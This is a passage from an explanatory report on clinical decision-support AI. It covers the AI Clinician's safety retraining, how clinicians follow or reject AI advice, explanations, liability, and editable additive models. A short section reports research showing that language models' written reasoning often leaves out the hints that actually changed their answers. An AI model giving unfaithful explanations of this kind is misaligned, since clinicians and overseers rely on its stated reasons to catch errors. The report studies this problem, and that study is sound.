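Liu and colleagues later trained their own system on 21,189 intensive care stays and found a related bias, this time against aggressive treatment. Their estimates for no treatment and for the doctors' treatment did not differ significantly. They traced the bias to states that grouped very sick and less sick patients together. The sicker patients in such a state get more drugs and die more often, so the drugs look harmful. This is the reverse of the error in the pneumonia records, where treatment had made a dangerous condition look safe.

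To reduce the bias, Liu and colleagues regrouped the patients so that those in the same state were more alike in their illness and treatment. Their system also shows a range of acceptable doses and marks those that never occurred in the data, so a doctor can see when the records contain no evidence about a dose. A single recommendation would not show this. The system still rated 69.9% of the doctors' decisions as worse than its own choice, which is a lot of disagreement for a method that cannot determine what would have happened to those patients under different treatment.

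Simulations built from the same records have the same gap. *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) turned the records into a simulated intensive care unit for testing algorithms. In the simulation, 78% of patients survived under random treatment and 88% under the best policy. About 80% of the real patients survived, so random dosing in the simulation did nearly as well as the doctors. One reason is that when an algorithm chooses a dose that doctors rarely gave to patients in that state, the simulation substitutes the average effect of the doses they gave more often. A dangerous new dose would therefore look no worse than ordinary care. Choudhary and colleagues warn against using the simulation to guide treatment.

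### Four hazardous scenarios

Past records could not show which unusual doses were safe, so the developers worked with safety engineers from the University of York to define some that were clearly unsafe. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes how they followed a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems). Users of AMLAS first identify hazards in the system's intended setting and turn these into safety requirements for the model. They then check that the data, training, tests and deployment meet those requirements. If a test reveals a problem, they change the model. The evidence they collect throughout goes into the safety case.

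Clinical experts used their experience and the literature to define four scenarios, covering too little and too much of each treatment. Two of the scenarios use central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to how much fluid the patient has. The researchers then counted how often each scenario occurred among 984,269 decision points in MIMIC-III, the database used to train the system.

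| Scenario | Patient's condition | Hazardous choice | Times condition occurred | Times clinicians made the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| B | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor level, above 0.65 µg/kg/min | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | Mean arterial pressure 55 or less, central venous pressure 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 356 (53.8%) |
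| D | Mean arterial pressure 75 or more, more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid, central venous pressure 15 or more | Highest fluid level, above 240 mL an hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

The original AI Clinician made the hazardous choice less often than clinicians in scenarios A, B and D, and the difference in C was not statistically significant. Low and high blood pressure have no agreed thresholds, so the researchers repeated the comparison with a range of them. Their statistical test treats each decision as independent, although many came from the same patient, so it probably overstates how certain the differences are.

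The scenarios themselves are open to question, because doctors left very low blood pressure untreated more than half the time. This suggests either widespread poor care or good reasons that the records don't contain. Festor and colleagues found that doctors were more likely to leave it untreated when patients were less sick in other respects, so they may have knowingly tolerated the low reading. Some patients were probably also near the end of life, despite attempts to exclude them. In scenario D, doctors tended to give large amounts of fluid to patients producing little urine, a common practice that may not help the kidneys and can do harm.

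### Retraining with a penalty

The researchers next changed the system's reward, subtracting 30 points whenever a decision in the training data matched one of the four scenarios. They found by trial and error that this penalty was enough to change the policy. They then retrained the system with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action directly from recorded sequences of treatment, without first estimating the transition probabilities.

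Clinicians made a hazardous choice at 21,489 decision points, or 2.2% of all decision points. (The four counts in the table add up to 1,000 more than this, possibly because some decisions fit two scenarios.) The original system recommended such a choice at 20,079 points and the retrained system at 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the clinicians and 6% fewer than the original system. The retrained system also recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, possibly for low blood pressure that the original system would have left untreated.

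The penalty worked as intended, but 18,929 hazardous recommendations remained. A penalty lowers a choice's score without forbidding it. If survival was still worth +100 and death −100, a 30-point penalty equals a 15-percentage-point change in the chance of survival, so the system would still recommend a hazardous dose if it predicted a larger benefit than that. Grouping patients into states may also contribute. Patients with a pressure of 54 can share a state with patients at 60 and get the same recommendation, although it counts as hazardous only for those at 54.

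Blocking the four choices completely would have reduced the count to zero, but it would also have ruled them out for patients who need them. For example, doctors sometimes raise blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage to keep blood flowing through narrowed arteries.

Festor and colleagues also estimated the value of each policy. The medians were 0 for the clinicians, 99.5 for the original system and 90 for the retrained one. They concluded that the system had become safer with little loss of performance, but these scores aren't directly comparable. The retrained system's score includes penalties that the other two do not, so it could fall even if the same patients survived. Survival could also have fallen without this being clear from the score, because it combines deaths and penalties in a single number.

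The size of the estimates is another reason for doubt. On a scale from −100 (death) to +100 (survival), ignoring the small discount for later rewards, a policy under which a share p of patients survives has a value of 200p − 100. The clinicians' value of 0 would mean that half of their patients died, when about a fifth did, and the original system's value of 99.5 would mean that nearly all patients would survive under its policy. The 2018 evaluation gave the clinicians 56.9, which is much closer to the actual death rate. Unless Festor and colleagues used a different scale, the estimates are too far from reality to show that retraining preserved the system's performance. The counts of hazardous choices do not depend on these estimates and are more reliable.

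### What the four scenarios leave out

All four scenarios concern a dose at a single moment, so none covers sudden changes in dose. A system could avoid all four and still take a patient from a high dose of vasopressor to none at once. The scenarios omit this hazard even though two of the researchers, Jia and Habli, had worked on it. The scenarios also do not settle the dispute with Jeter and colleagues. Scenario B applies only to the highest dose at a pressure above 95, so a moderate dose for a patient with a pressure of 80 carries no penalty, and the retrained system's greater use of low doses might even make such advice more common.

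The scenarios only partly protect patients with fluid overload. Scenario D requires more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid, a high central venous pressure and the highest rate of infusion, so it would not cover a patient with six litres of excess fluid and fluid in the lungs. Festor and colleagues listed heart failure and fluid in the lungs among the hazards that a finished system should also cover, and AMLAS allows a team to add scenarios in later rounds.

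Like other hazard methods, adding scenarios helps only with hazards someone has thought of. The penalty could also discourage a correct but unorthodox choice. Some trials were already testing whether certain patients do better with lower blood pressure than doctors usually aim for. If a system learned from the records that not treating a pressure of 54 was safer for a particular group, the penalty would push it back towards treatment whether or not the system was right.

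The researchers also did not estimate how much harm the four choices cause. They did not compare the outcomes of patients who received "safe" and "unsafe" doses, because they would have faced the same problems of off-policy evaluation. The total therefore counts an untreated low blood pressure and an excessive vasopressor dose equally, although one may be far more dangerous than the other.

### Studies in hospitals

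AMLAS also covers testing a system where doctors will use it, which Festor and colleagues left for later. The protocol for Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* describes an observational study in four intensive care units across two NHS trusts. The software would run in real time while researchers recorded how reliably it worked and what doses the doctors chose. Such a study can reveal missing data, delays and differences between British patients and the American patients in the training records, but not whether the recommended doses would have saved more lives.

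A second study, planned for February to June 2023 with 64 participants, was to ask doctors about the advice. According to MedPath, which reproduces the study's registry entry, doctors would judge whether each suggested dose was appropriate, too high or too low, and say whether it would change their own prescription. They would also say whether they would step in if a machine were about to give the dose automatically. This last question helps separate ordinary disagreement from doses that doctors consider dangerous, but it again uses doctors' opinions as the reference standard. AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of the registry entry retrieved in June 2026, lists the study's status as unknown and shows no update since February 2023.

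Later experiments examined how this kind of advice affects doctors' decisions. They include *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) and *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, October 2026). A recent review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, covers reinforcement learning and two narrower approaches: forecasting how much fluid a patient will need and estimating whether the patient will respond to it. Estimates of the response are easier to check because a doctor who gives the fluid can see within hours whether the patient's circulation improves.

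## Can clinicians tell a wrong unexpected output from a right one?

Manufacturers often name the clinician as the final safeguard, with the software advising and a doctor who knows the patient deciding. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have built the same expectation into their rules. This safeguard works only if doctors follow surprising outputs more often when they are right than when they are wrong.

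### Oversight in law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice unexpected performance, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically. The article does not mention the opposite mistake of overriding a correct output.

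Most medical devices that use AI count as high-risk because an outside body has to assess them before sale. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* notes that a few devices that makers can certify themselves may fall outside the category. Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices. An amendment postponed the date for high-risk AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission has also proposed making the medical device rules the main framework and applying the AI Act to devices only to a limited extent, so the position could change again.

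A maker can warn users about automation bias, but the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist reads in an hour. *Automation bias in the AI Act* similarly argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check a recommendation helps determine whether software is a medical device. A 2016 law excluded some decision-support software from the definition, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exclusion. Among other criteria, the maker must intend the software to let a professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the recommendation. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) distinguishes the resulting "device" software, which the FDA regulates,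 from "non-device" software, which it does not. Software that analyses medical images, such as X-rays, fails a different criterion, so it is a device even if a clinician can review the basis for its output.

The FDA's current guidance dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued on 6 January. Software for time-critical decisions may now fail the independent-review test, presumably because a doctor in a hurry has too little time to review the basis for its advice. The FDA has still not explained which decisions are time-critical, as Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) points out. Advice on vasopressors for a patient in shock would seem to be time-critical, unlike advice on a repeat prescription.

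The FDA has also relaxed its rule that non-device software must offer a list of options. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the agency will no longer enforce device requirements against software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation and meets the other criteria. A doctor who sees only one recommendation has to think of alternatives without a list as a reminder that they exist.

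Neither Article 14 nor the American criterion sets a minimum for how many wrong outputs clinicians must catch. A maker could satisfy both with a well-designed screen and clear documentation, even if clinicians accepted most of the errors.

### The dilemma of the final decision

Habli and colleagues argue that giving the clinician the final decision creates a dilemma. The software adds little if the clinician takes the time to form an independent opinion, but if the clinician accepts its advice without forming one, nobody has checked that advice.

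Philosophers commonly set two conditions for holding a person responsible for an action: control over the action and sufficient understanding of it. The doctor meets both conditions for the final choice, but cannot change how the software reached its recommendation and often cannot find out. This also creates a problem for safety engineers, who cannot establish that the software is safe by assessing it alone, because its safety depends on what the doctor does with the advice.

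The first half of the dilemma is too pessimistic if clinicians can form their own opinion quickly. In the melanoma experiment, clinicians judged each lesion before seeing the AI's advice, and the advice still helped them. A second opinion that differs from the first is useful if the doctor can judge which one to keep.

A simple measure of that ability is

discrimination = P(follow the advice | it is right) − P(follow the advice | it is wrong)

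In the melanoma experiment, clinicians followed the AI in 199 of the 359 disagreements where it was right (55.4%) and in 64 of the 146 where it was wrong (43.8%). Their discrimination, the difference between these two rates, was 11.6 percentage points. Following contradictory advice at random would give zero, and always choosing correctly would give 100. The clinicians gained from the advice mainly because the AI was right in most disagreements, and only a little because they could recognize its errors.

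### Following wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed an AI had made the suggestions. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

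| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap within each row reflects both the help that right suggestions probably gave the readers and the harm done by wrong ones. The differences between the rows are easier to interpret. All three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that checked its radiologists only in those cases would not learn which of them could still read correctly when the software was wrong. Even the most experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

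Training in how AI works may not be enough to prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all taken a course on AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. One group received advice without errors, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. Diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, accuracy on those cases was about 28 points lower in the second group.

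Experiments like these use planted errors and imaginary patients. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) instead examined errors that a language model made in real consultations, using records from July to September 2024 from 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most staff were clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe independently but are not physicians. Staff could press a button in the electronic record to send the visit's notes, without the patient's identity, to GPT-4o, and its reply appeared in a text box. They used the tool in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations.

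A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 of these encounters and judged that 115 replies (7.8%) contained harmful recommendations, 37 of them a major safety concern. In the final notes, clinicians seemed to have adopted the harmful advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, together 58% of the harmful replies. They had not acted on it in the other 48. Follow-up reviews found that no patient had been harmed as a result.

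The panel inferred adoption from the notes, which cannot always show whether the model's reply caused the clinician's decision. Inappropriate drugs were the most common problem, with 54 cases, but in 37 cases the reply left out a critical diagnosis. A clinician who had already missed the same diagnosis would appear to have adopted the omission just by continuing as before. The reply would then have falsely confirmed the clinician's existing view rather than changed a correct one.

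A local clinician could easily recognize some of the model's errors. It expanded "FGC", which the clinic used for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that reading is unremarkable at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. A misplaced drug recommendation is harder to catch because it looks like ordinary advice. The panel judged that 99% of the replies agreed with local guidelines, so a clinician who checked only whether the advice followed them would have accepted many of the harmful replies.

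The clinicians' own notes were no safer. Before they consulted the model, there were already safety concerns in 547 of the 1,469 records (37%), and in 137 the potential harm was severe or life-threatening. A clinic that switched off the model because of its 115 harmful replies would still have had these problems, and would have lost its help with some of them.

Relying on advice could also weaken clinicians' ability to judge it. Challen (2019), in *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence*, cites an older experiment in which wrong computer readings of electrocardiograms swayed doctors. He found limited evidence that experienced people lose skills when they use decision support, but thought it clearer that people who train with it never acquire the skills to work without it. If so, the inexperienced readers in the mammography experiment may not improve the way their senior colleagues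 did, because those colleagues learned to read mammograms without the software.

### Rejecting right advice

The Kenyan records also contain unexpected conclusions that were right. A 25-year-old woman had a runny nose, and the clinician diagnosed only rhinitis. The model identified anaemia with small red cells from her blood count and suggested iron deficiency, which the clinician added to the notes. In another case, the model connected a child's soiling with possible constipation. The clinician examined the child, diagnosed encopresis (soiling linked to constipation) and prescribed laxatives and a toileting routine.

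In most encounters (917, or 62%), Agweyu and colleagues found that the clinician changed nothing in response to the model. Often there may have been nothing to change. But among the records where the panel identified a risk in the initial notes, it judged that the model's advice had reduced the risk in only 118 of 666 (18%). By comparison, 58% of harmful replies reached the final notes. These percentages are not strictly comparable, because a reply could be sound without addressing the particular risk. However, the panel thought that 97% of the replies entirely or mostly addressed the clinical issues in the notes, which suggests that clinicians left much useful advice unused. The replies ran to several paragraphs, and busy staff may not have read them to the end.

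A randomised trial in the United States had a similar result. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the other half could use only those sources. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

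The trial shows that access to a more accurate system does not by itself make doctors more accurate, but not how often they rejected a correct answer that was on the screen. Some physicians probably did see the right answer and dismiss it. But they may also have received worse answers than GPT-4 gave when it worked alone, because they wrote their own prompts, while the researchers had written careful ones for GPT-4.

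Experiments with radiologists provide more direct evidence, because researchers can show each of them the same prediction. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) asked 180 radiologists to estimate the probability of disease on chest X-rays, with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than most of them, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The researchers compared each radiologist's estimates with those that would result from correctly combining the radiologist's own reading with the AI's prediction, and found two mistakes.

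One mistake was that radiologists gave the AI too little weight. In an invented example, a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If the AI's result is four times as likely in a patient with pneumonia as in one without it, the odds should rise to 4 to 4, a probability of 50%. A radiologist who gave this evidence half its proper weight would multiply the odds by two, the square root of four, and reach only 33%.

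The radiologists' other mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading. If a radiologist and the AI both reacted to the same faint shadow, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the shadow is counted twice. A radiologist who makes both mistakes can be too slow to change an opinion when the AI disagrees and too confident when it agrees.

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina observed radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. The departments used AI tools to look for breast cancer, look for lung cancer and estimate the age of children's bones. In all three, the AI results often differed from the radiologist's first impression and came without reasons, which left the radiologists less certain than before.

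Only one department consistently used the AI's results in its final judgements. Its radiologists took time to investigate disagreements by going back to the images and trying to relate the AI's finding to what they knew. Radiologists in the other two departments didn't do this and generally left the results out of their decisions. All three departments nominally had AI support with human oversight, but in two of them a correct unexpected result would probably have had no effect on the patient. The successful department avoided Habli's dilemma by taking this extra time, which may not be possible where doctors have a long queue of scans.

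### Sepsis advice in intensive care

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 24 intensive care clinicians thought aloud as they made decisions about real past cases with recommendations from the AI Clinician.

The researchers sorted the clinicians into four groups. Some ignored the advice throughout. Some relied on at least part of it in every decision. A third group considered each recommendation and accepted or rejected it as a whole. The fourth group negotiated, following one part of the advice and adjusting or delaying another.

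Negotiation makes the system harder to assess, even though it looks like good clinical sense. The AI Clinician's estimates apply to a combination of fluid and vasopressor. If it recommends less fluid with more vasopressor, and the doctor accepts the lower fluid but delays the vasopressor, the patient receives a treatment that differs from both the software's recommendation and usual practice, and could be better or worse than either. A count of how often doctors accept or override advice would not record this properly.

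This study could not measure how well doctors tell wrong recommendations from right ones, because no one knew the best treatment. Researchers can avoid this problem by making some recommendations plainly dangerous. *Evaluating the human safety net* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2023) did this with 38 intensive care doctors who treated simulated patients in a mock hospital room. Most of the doctors promptly rejected the unsafe recommendations, and many asked to speak to a senior colleague. This is a much better result than the mammography experiment's.

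The kind of error may account for much of the difference. A dose that breaks a rule every intensive care doctor knows is more alarming than a mammogram in the wrong category, which is a matter of degree. The simulation supports the view that clinicians stop extreme mistakes, but it provides little evidence about whether they would stop a dose that is only somewhat too high. Even in the simulation, an experimenter playing the bedside nurse persuaded a few doctors to accept unsafe advice. After seeing a recommendation, the doctors seldom checked it against the patient's charts and monitors, so they seem to have judged it mainly by what they already knew.

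Some researchers think a recommendation is the wrong thing to show. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) point out that conventional systems tend to be most accurate in straightforward cases, where experts need them least. They interviewed six intensive care teams and then asked 25 physicians to treat complex sepsis cases using screens that combined eight types of information, including unusual features of the case, what other doctors had done and a recommended plan. On one screen, the doctor chose a plan and the software predicted the risk that the patient would later need a second-line drug.

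Some kinds of information helped the physicians resolve a contradiction in the case, and others led them to consider an alternative or settle on a plan. Physicians valued information that added to what they knew and was relevant to the decision they were making at the time. The study did not test whether they made better decisions. Its approach could still make an unexpected conclusion easier to assess, because a doctor can check a claim such as "this patient's lactate is high for someone with this blood pressure" against the record, but cannot check a recommended dose that way.

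### Do explanations help?

If a doctor cannot judge a surprising output unaided, an explanation might show whether it rests on a real sign of disease or on a shortcut. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, tested this with 457 American hospital clinicians. They read short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some saw predictions from a standard AI, and others saw predictions from models the researchers had deliberately biased, such as one that overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. In some cases, the clinicians also saw an explanation in the form of a chest X-ray with highlights on the regions that had influenced the model.

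Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations. Explanations recovered about two of the eleven points lost with the biased models, and that difference could have been due to chance. The explanations sometimes highlighted parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the lungs, which should have been a warning, but most clinicians did not treat it as one.

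A doctor may not look at the explanation when it matters. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 19 intensive care physicians in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* (2024). The physicians prescribed treatment before and after they saw a recommendation, which came with four types of explanation. They looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, so they had evidently noticed something odd. But they didn't look appreciably longer at any of the explanations when the recommendation was unsafe. The time they spent looking at the explanations was also unrelated to how useful they said the explanations were.

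The prescribing experiment *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* had a similar result with 86 intensive care doctors. AI suggestions strongly influenced the doses they chose, but adding a simple explanation did not increase that influence. Doctors' opinions of the explanations did not predict whether the explanations affected them. A manufacturer's report that doctors like its explanations is therefore very weak evidence of safety.

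Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, convened doctors, regulators and data scientists to examine this question. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's four workshops and a pilot study. The group looked at three models that predicted heart attacks in 10,000 artificial patients, whose data imitated real primary care records, and considered three kinds of explanation. A local explanation shows which features influenced the prediction for one patient. A global explanation shows which features influence the model's predictions in general. A counterfactual explanation shows what would have to differ, such as the patient's smoking, for the prediction to change.

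In the pilot, local explanations increased clinicians' trust and overall diagnostic accuracy, though the group was concerned that clinicians relied on the AI too much. More trust is good only if it is selective. Clinicians who trust every output more will accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones, and their overall accuracy will still rise if the system is usually right. Researchers can learn whether explanations improve judgement only by reporting results separately for right and wrong outputs, as Jabbour and her colleagues did.

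Local and global explanations would help with different problems. A local explanation might show that asthma had lowered one pneumonia patient's predicted risk, and a doctor who knew how hospitals treat asthmatics could discount the lower estimate. A doctor who didn't know this would learn only that asthma had strongly influenced the prediction. A global explanation would show the same pattern across all patients. Doctors at the bedside would rarely have time to study it, so it is more useful to the people who check a model before hospitals use it.

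#### A language model's reasons

A language model can explain its answer in ordinary sentences, which are much easier to follow than a highlighted X-ray. However, the model generates these sentences the same way as the rest of its output, and they may not describe the computation that led to the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes that computation.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested whether models' written reasoning reflects how they reach their answers. They steered models towards particular answers to multiple-choice questions, for example by suggesting an answer in the prompt, or by first showing worked examples in which the correct answer was always the first option. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' written reasoning almost never mentioned these influences and gave plausible arguments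 for the wrong answer.

Newer models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer have the same problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints about the answer to questions and selected cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The questions were not clinical, and later models may do better or worse. But a hospital note contains many potential hints, such as a colleague's provisional diagnosis or a patient's social circumstances. If a word like "unhoused" changed a recommendation, the doctor could not count on finding it among the stated reasons.

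An unfaithful explanation can still be useful if the doctor treats it as an argument and checks it. When a model attributes a patient's tiredness to iron deficiency and cites small red cells, the doctor can look at the blood count. If the cells are small, this finding supports the diagnosis however the model reached it. Checking protects against invented facts and poor logic, but not against an argument that omits evidence against its conclusion.

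### Liability for following or overriding

Doctors also have to consider what happens if they decide wrongly. In English law, under the 1957 case *Bolam*, doctors are not negligent if they followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if the decision turned out badly. *Bolitho* later added that the opinion must have a logical basis. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, applies these tests to clinical AI and concludes that doctors have no general duty to follow its recommendations at present.

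She argues that a system's better average accuracy is not enough to create one. A patient who sued would have to show that the system was better than that doctor in that patient's case. The melanoma experiment illustrates the difficulty. The AI was more accurate than most of the clinicians, but the best clinicians were right in two-thirds of their disagreements with it.

Berz argues that doctors could have a duty to follow the system's advice only if three conditions hold. The hospital must be using the system lawfully and within its intended use. A body such as NICE, which issues guidance on treatments and technologies for the health service, must have endorsed the system. And the doctor must be able to understand, in clinical terms, why the system made the recommendation. A doctor who then overrode the advice would need a reason specific to the patient or to a known limitation of the system,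 and general unease about AI would not be enough. Berz is arguing about how courts should apply older cases, and judges may disagree.

Doctors can defend overriding unorthodox advice more easily than following it. Suppose the AI Clinician recommends a vasopressor for a patient with normal blood pressure. A doctor who overrides it and gives usual care can point to many colleagues who would have done the same, even if the recommendation was right and the patient dies. A doctor who follows it and harms the patient would have trouble finding a responsible body of opinion in support. Endorsement of the software would help that doctor's defence, but Berz warns that relying blindly on an output that contradicts the clinical signs, or that has no intelligible reason behind it, may itself be negligent. The safest course would be to confirm the conclusion by conventional means, such as an examination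 or a laboratory test, which is possible for a suspected tumour but not for a dose whose benefit appears only in survival statistics.

The law of foreseeability complicates claims over errors that nobody had predicted. A defendant may argue that a particular kind of misdiagnosis was not a known risk of the system when it happened. According to Berz, the patient could answer with data from many cases showing that the system had repeatedly failed in the same way. A family is unlikely to have such data, so the first patients harmed by a new type of error may find it hardest to win compensation.

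American jurors may be less inclined to protect a doctor who sticks to usual care. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 adults to judge a doctor who had received AI advice and whose patient was later harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, participants did not similarly favour doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care. The participants were members of the public who read a short description. They did not hear from lawyers or expert witnesses, or deliberate with other jurors.

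Written records could matter in either situation. English courts may draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep evidence it had a duty to keep, and Berz thinks the same could apply to AI. She recommends that doctors record the output and how they weighed it against the other evidence. The AI Act will also require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs for at least six months. *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 22 health professionals, found concern about confident errors and about who would answer for them. The researchers thought the interviews suggested that institutions need policies on how staff document, challenge and override outputs.

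Fear of liability may also affect which patients doctors consult the software about. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* describes a mathematical model of this decision by Tinglong Dai, who studies business analytics, and his colleagues. In the model, doctors use AI most when they expect it to agree with them, rather than when they are unsure, because rejecting its advice could count against them if the patient came to harm. Doctors who behaved this way would get many reassuring confirmations and see few unexpected conclusions, right or wrong. The model demonstrates an incentive, but finding out how many doctors act on it would require records of when they do and don't open the software.

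## How can unexpected behaviour be found before a system is used on patients?

Clinicians reject some wrong outputs but accept many others, so developers and hospitals try to find dangerous behaviour before a system is used on patients. They can read the model if it is simple enough, see how it responds to altered inputs, or run it on data from new patients and compare its outputs with what happened to them. The choice of test matters because the asthma rule would pass several of these.

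### Reading a model one curve at a time

The easiest models to check are those whose parts a person can look at separately. Generalized additive models, which exposed the treatment thresholds in the pneumonia data, have the general form

g(E[y]) = b₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ)

Here b₀ is a baseline, and each curve fⱼ turns one feature, such as age, into a score. E[y] is the expected outcome, and the function g depends on the kind of outcome. For death, g gives the log odds, as before. Caruana and colleagues also added terms for a few pairs of features, such as age and cancer, and a person can view each of these terms as a heat map.

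They shifted every curve so that its average across patients was zero. A score above zero therefore raises a patient's predicted risk, and a score below zero lowers it. About 10% of the patients died, which corresponds to a baseline of about −2.20. The age curve is flat at −0.27 up to the age of 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. If a patient's other features add nothing to the score, the model predicts:

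- at age 40, −2.20 − 0.27 = −2.47, or a 7.8% risk of death
- at age 86, −2.20 + 0.35 = −1.85, or a 13.6% risk of death

A clinician would expect this rise and could then look for features of the curve that medicine does not explain, such as the jumps at 67 and 86 and the fall after 100. Error bars show how much the curve varied when the developers refitted the model on 100 resamples of the data. They are wide above 90, where there are few patients, so the fall after 100 is probably due to chance. They are fairly narrow around 67, so that jump may be real. Caruana and colleagues suggested that retirement might change people's insurance and how early they seek care, but they could not rule out that age was a proxy for something missing from the records.

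Odd curves can also expose faults in the records. The heart rate curve did not distinguish between rates of 40 and 120, which led the developers to discover that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. This was apparently another result of the database recording normal values as zero.

On these data, the additive model was at least as accurate as random forests, a method that is much harder to read (AUC 0.857 versus 0.846). The number of terms is a bigger obstacle to checking a model this way. A doctor could go through the pneumonia model's 56 terms one by one, but the same researchers' model of hospital readmissions had more than 4,000. For that model, they showed only three patients, with the six terms that added most to each one's predicted risk. A dangerous curve that affects few patients, or that lowers their predicted risk, would be easy to miss in such a list. The approach also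 does not suit raw images, because a single pixel has no medical meaning.

### Editing out the asthma effect

*GAM CHANGER* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) introduced a tool that displays each curve and lets a doctor redraw it. In the paper's hypothetical example, a doctor deletes the bar for asthma in the pneumonia model, which raises the score for asthma from −0.2 to 0. With the baseline above, the predicted risk for an otherwise average patient with asthma rises from 8.3% to 10%.

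*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team later made this edit with a physician. The team called it conservative because the edited model treats asthma as neutral, while some doctors would argue that it should raise the risk. If nearly all the asthmatics in the pneumonia records received prompt care, the records cannot show how large that increase should be.

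Deleting the asthma column and retraining would be less reliable than editing the asthma curve, because the new model could recover part of the effect from wheezing, another of the 46 features. An edit leaves the other curves unchanged.

Experts who edit a model may remove a true finding. The pneumonia model rated patients over 100 as being at about the same risk as people 30 years younger. The team considered that people who live this long may have genes that help them recover. They did not know whether the finding was false, but they raised the predicted risk because they thought it would be worse to deny care to patients who need it.

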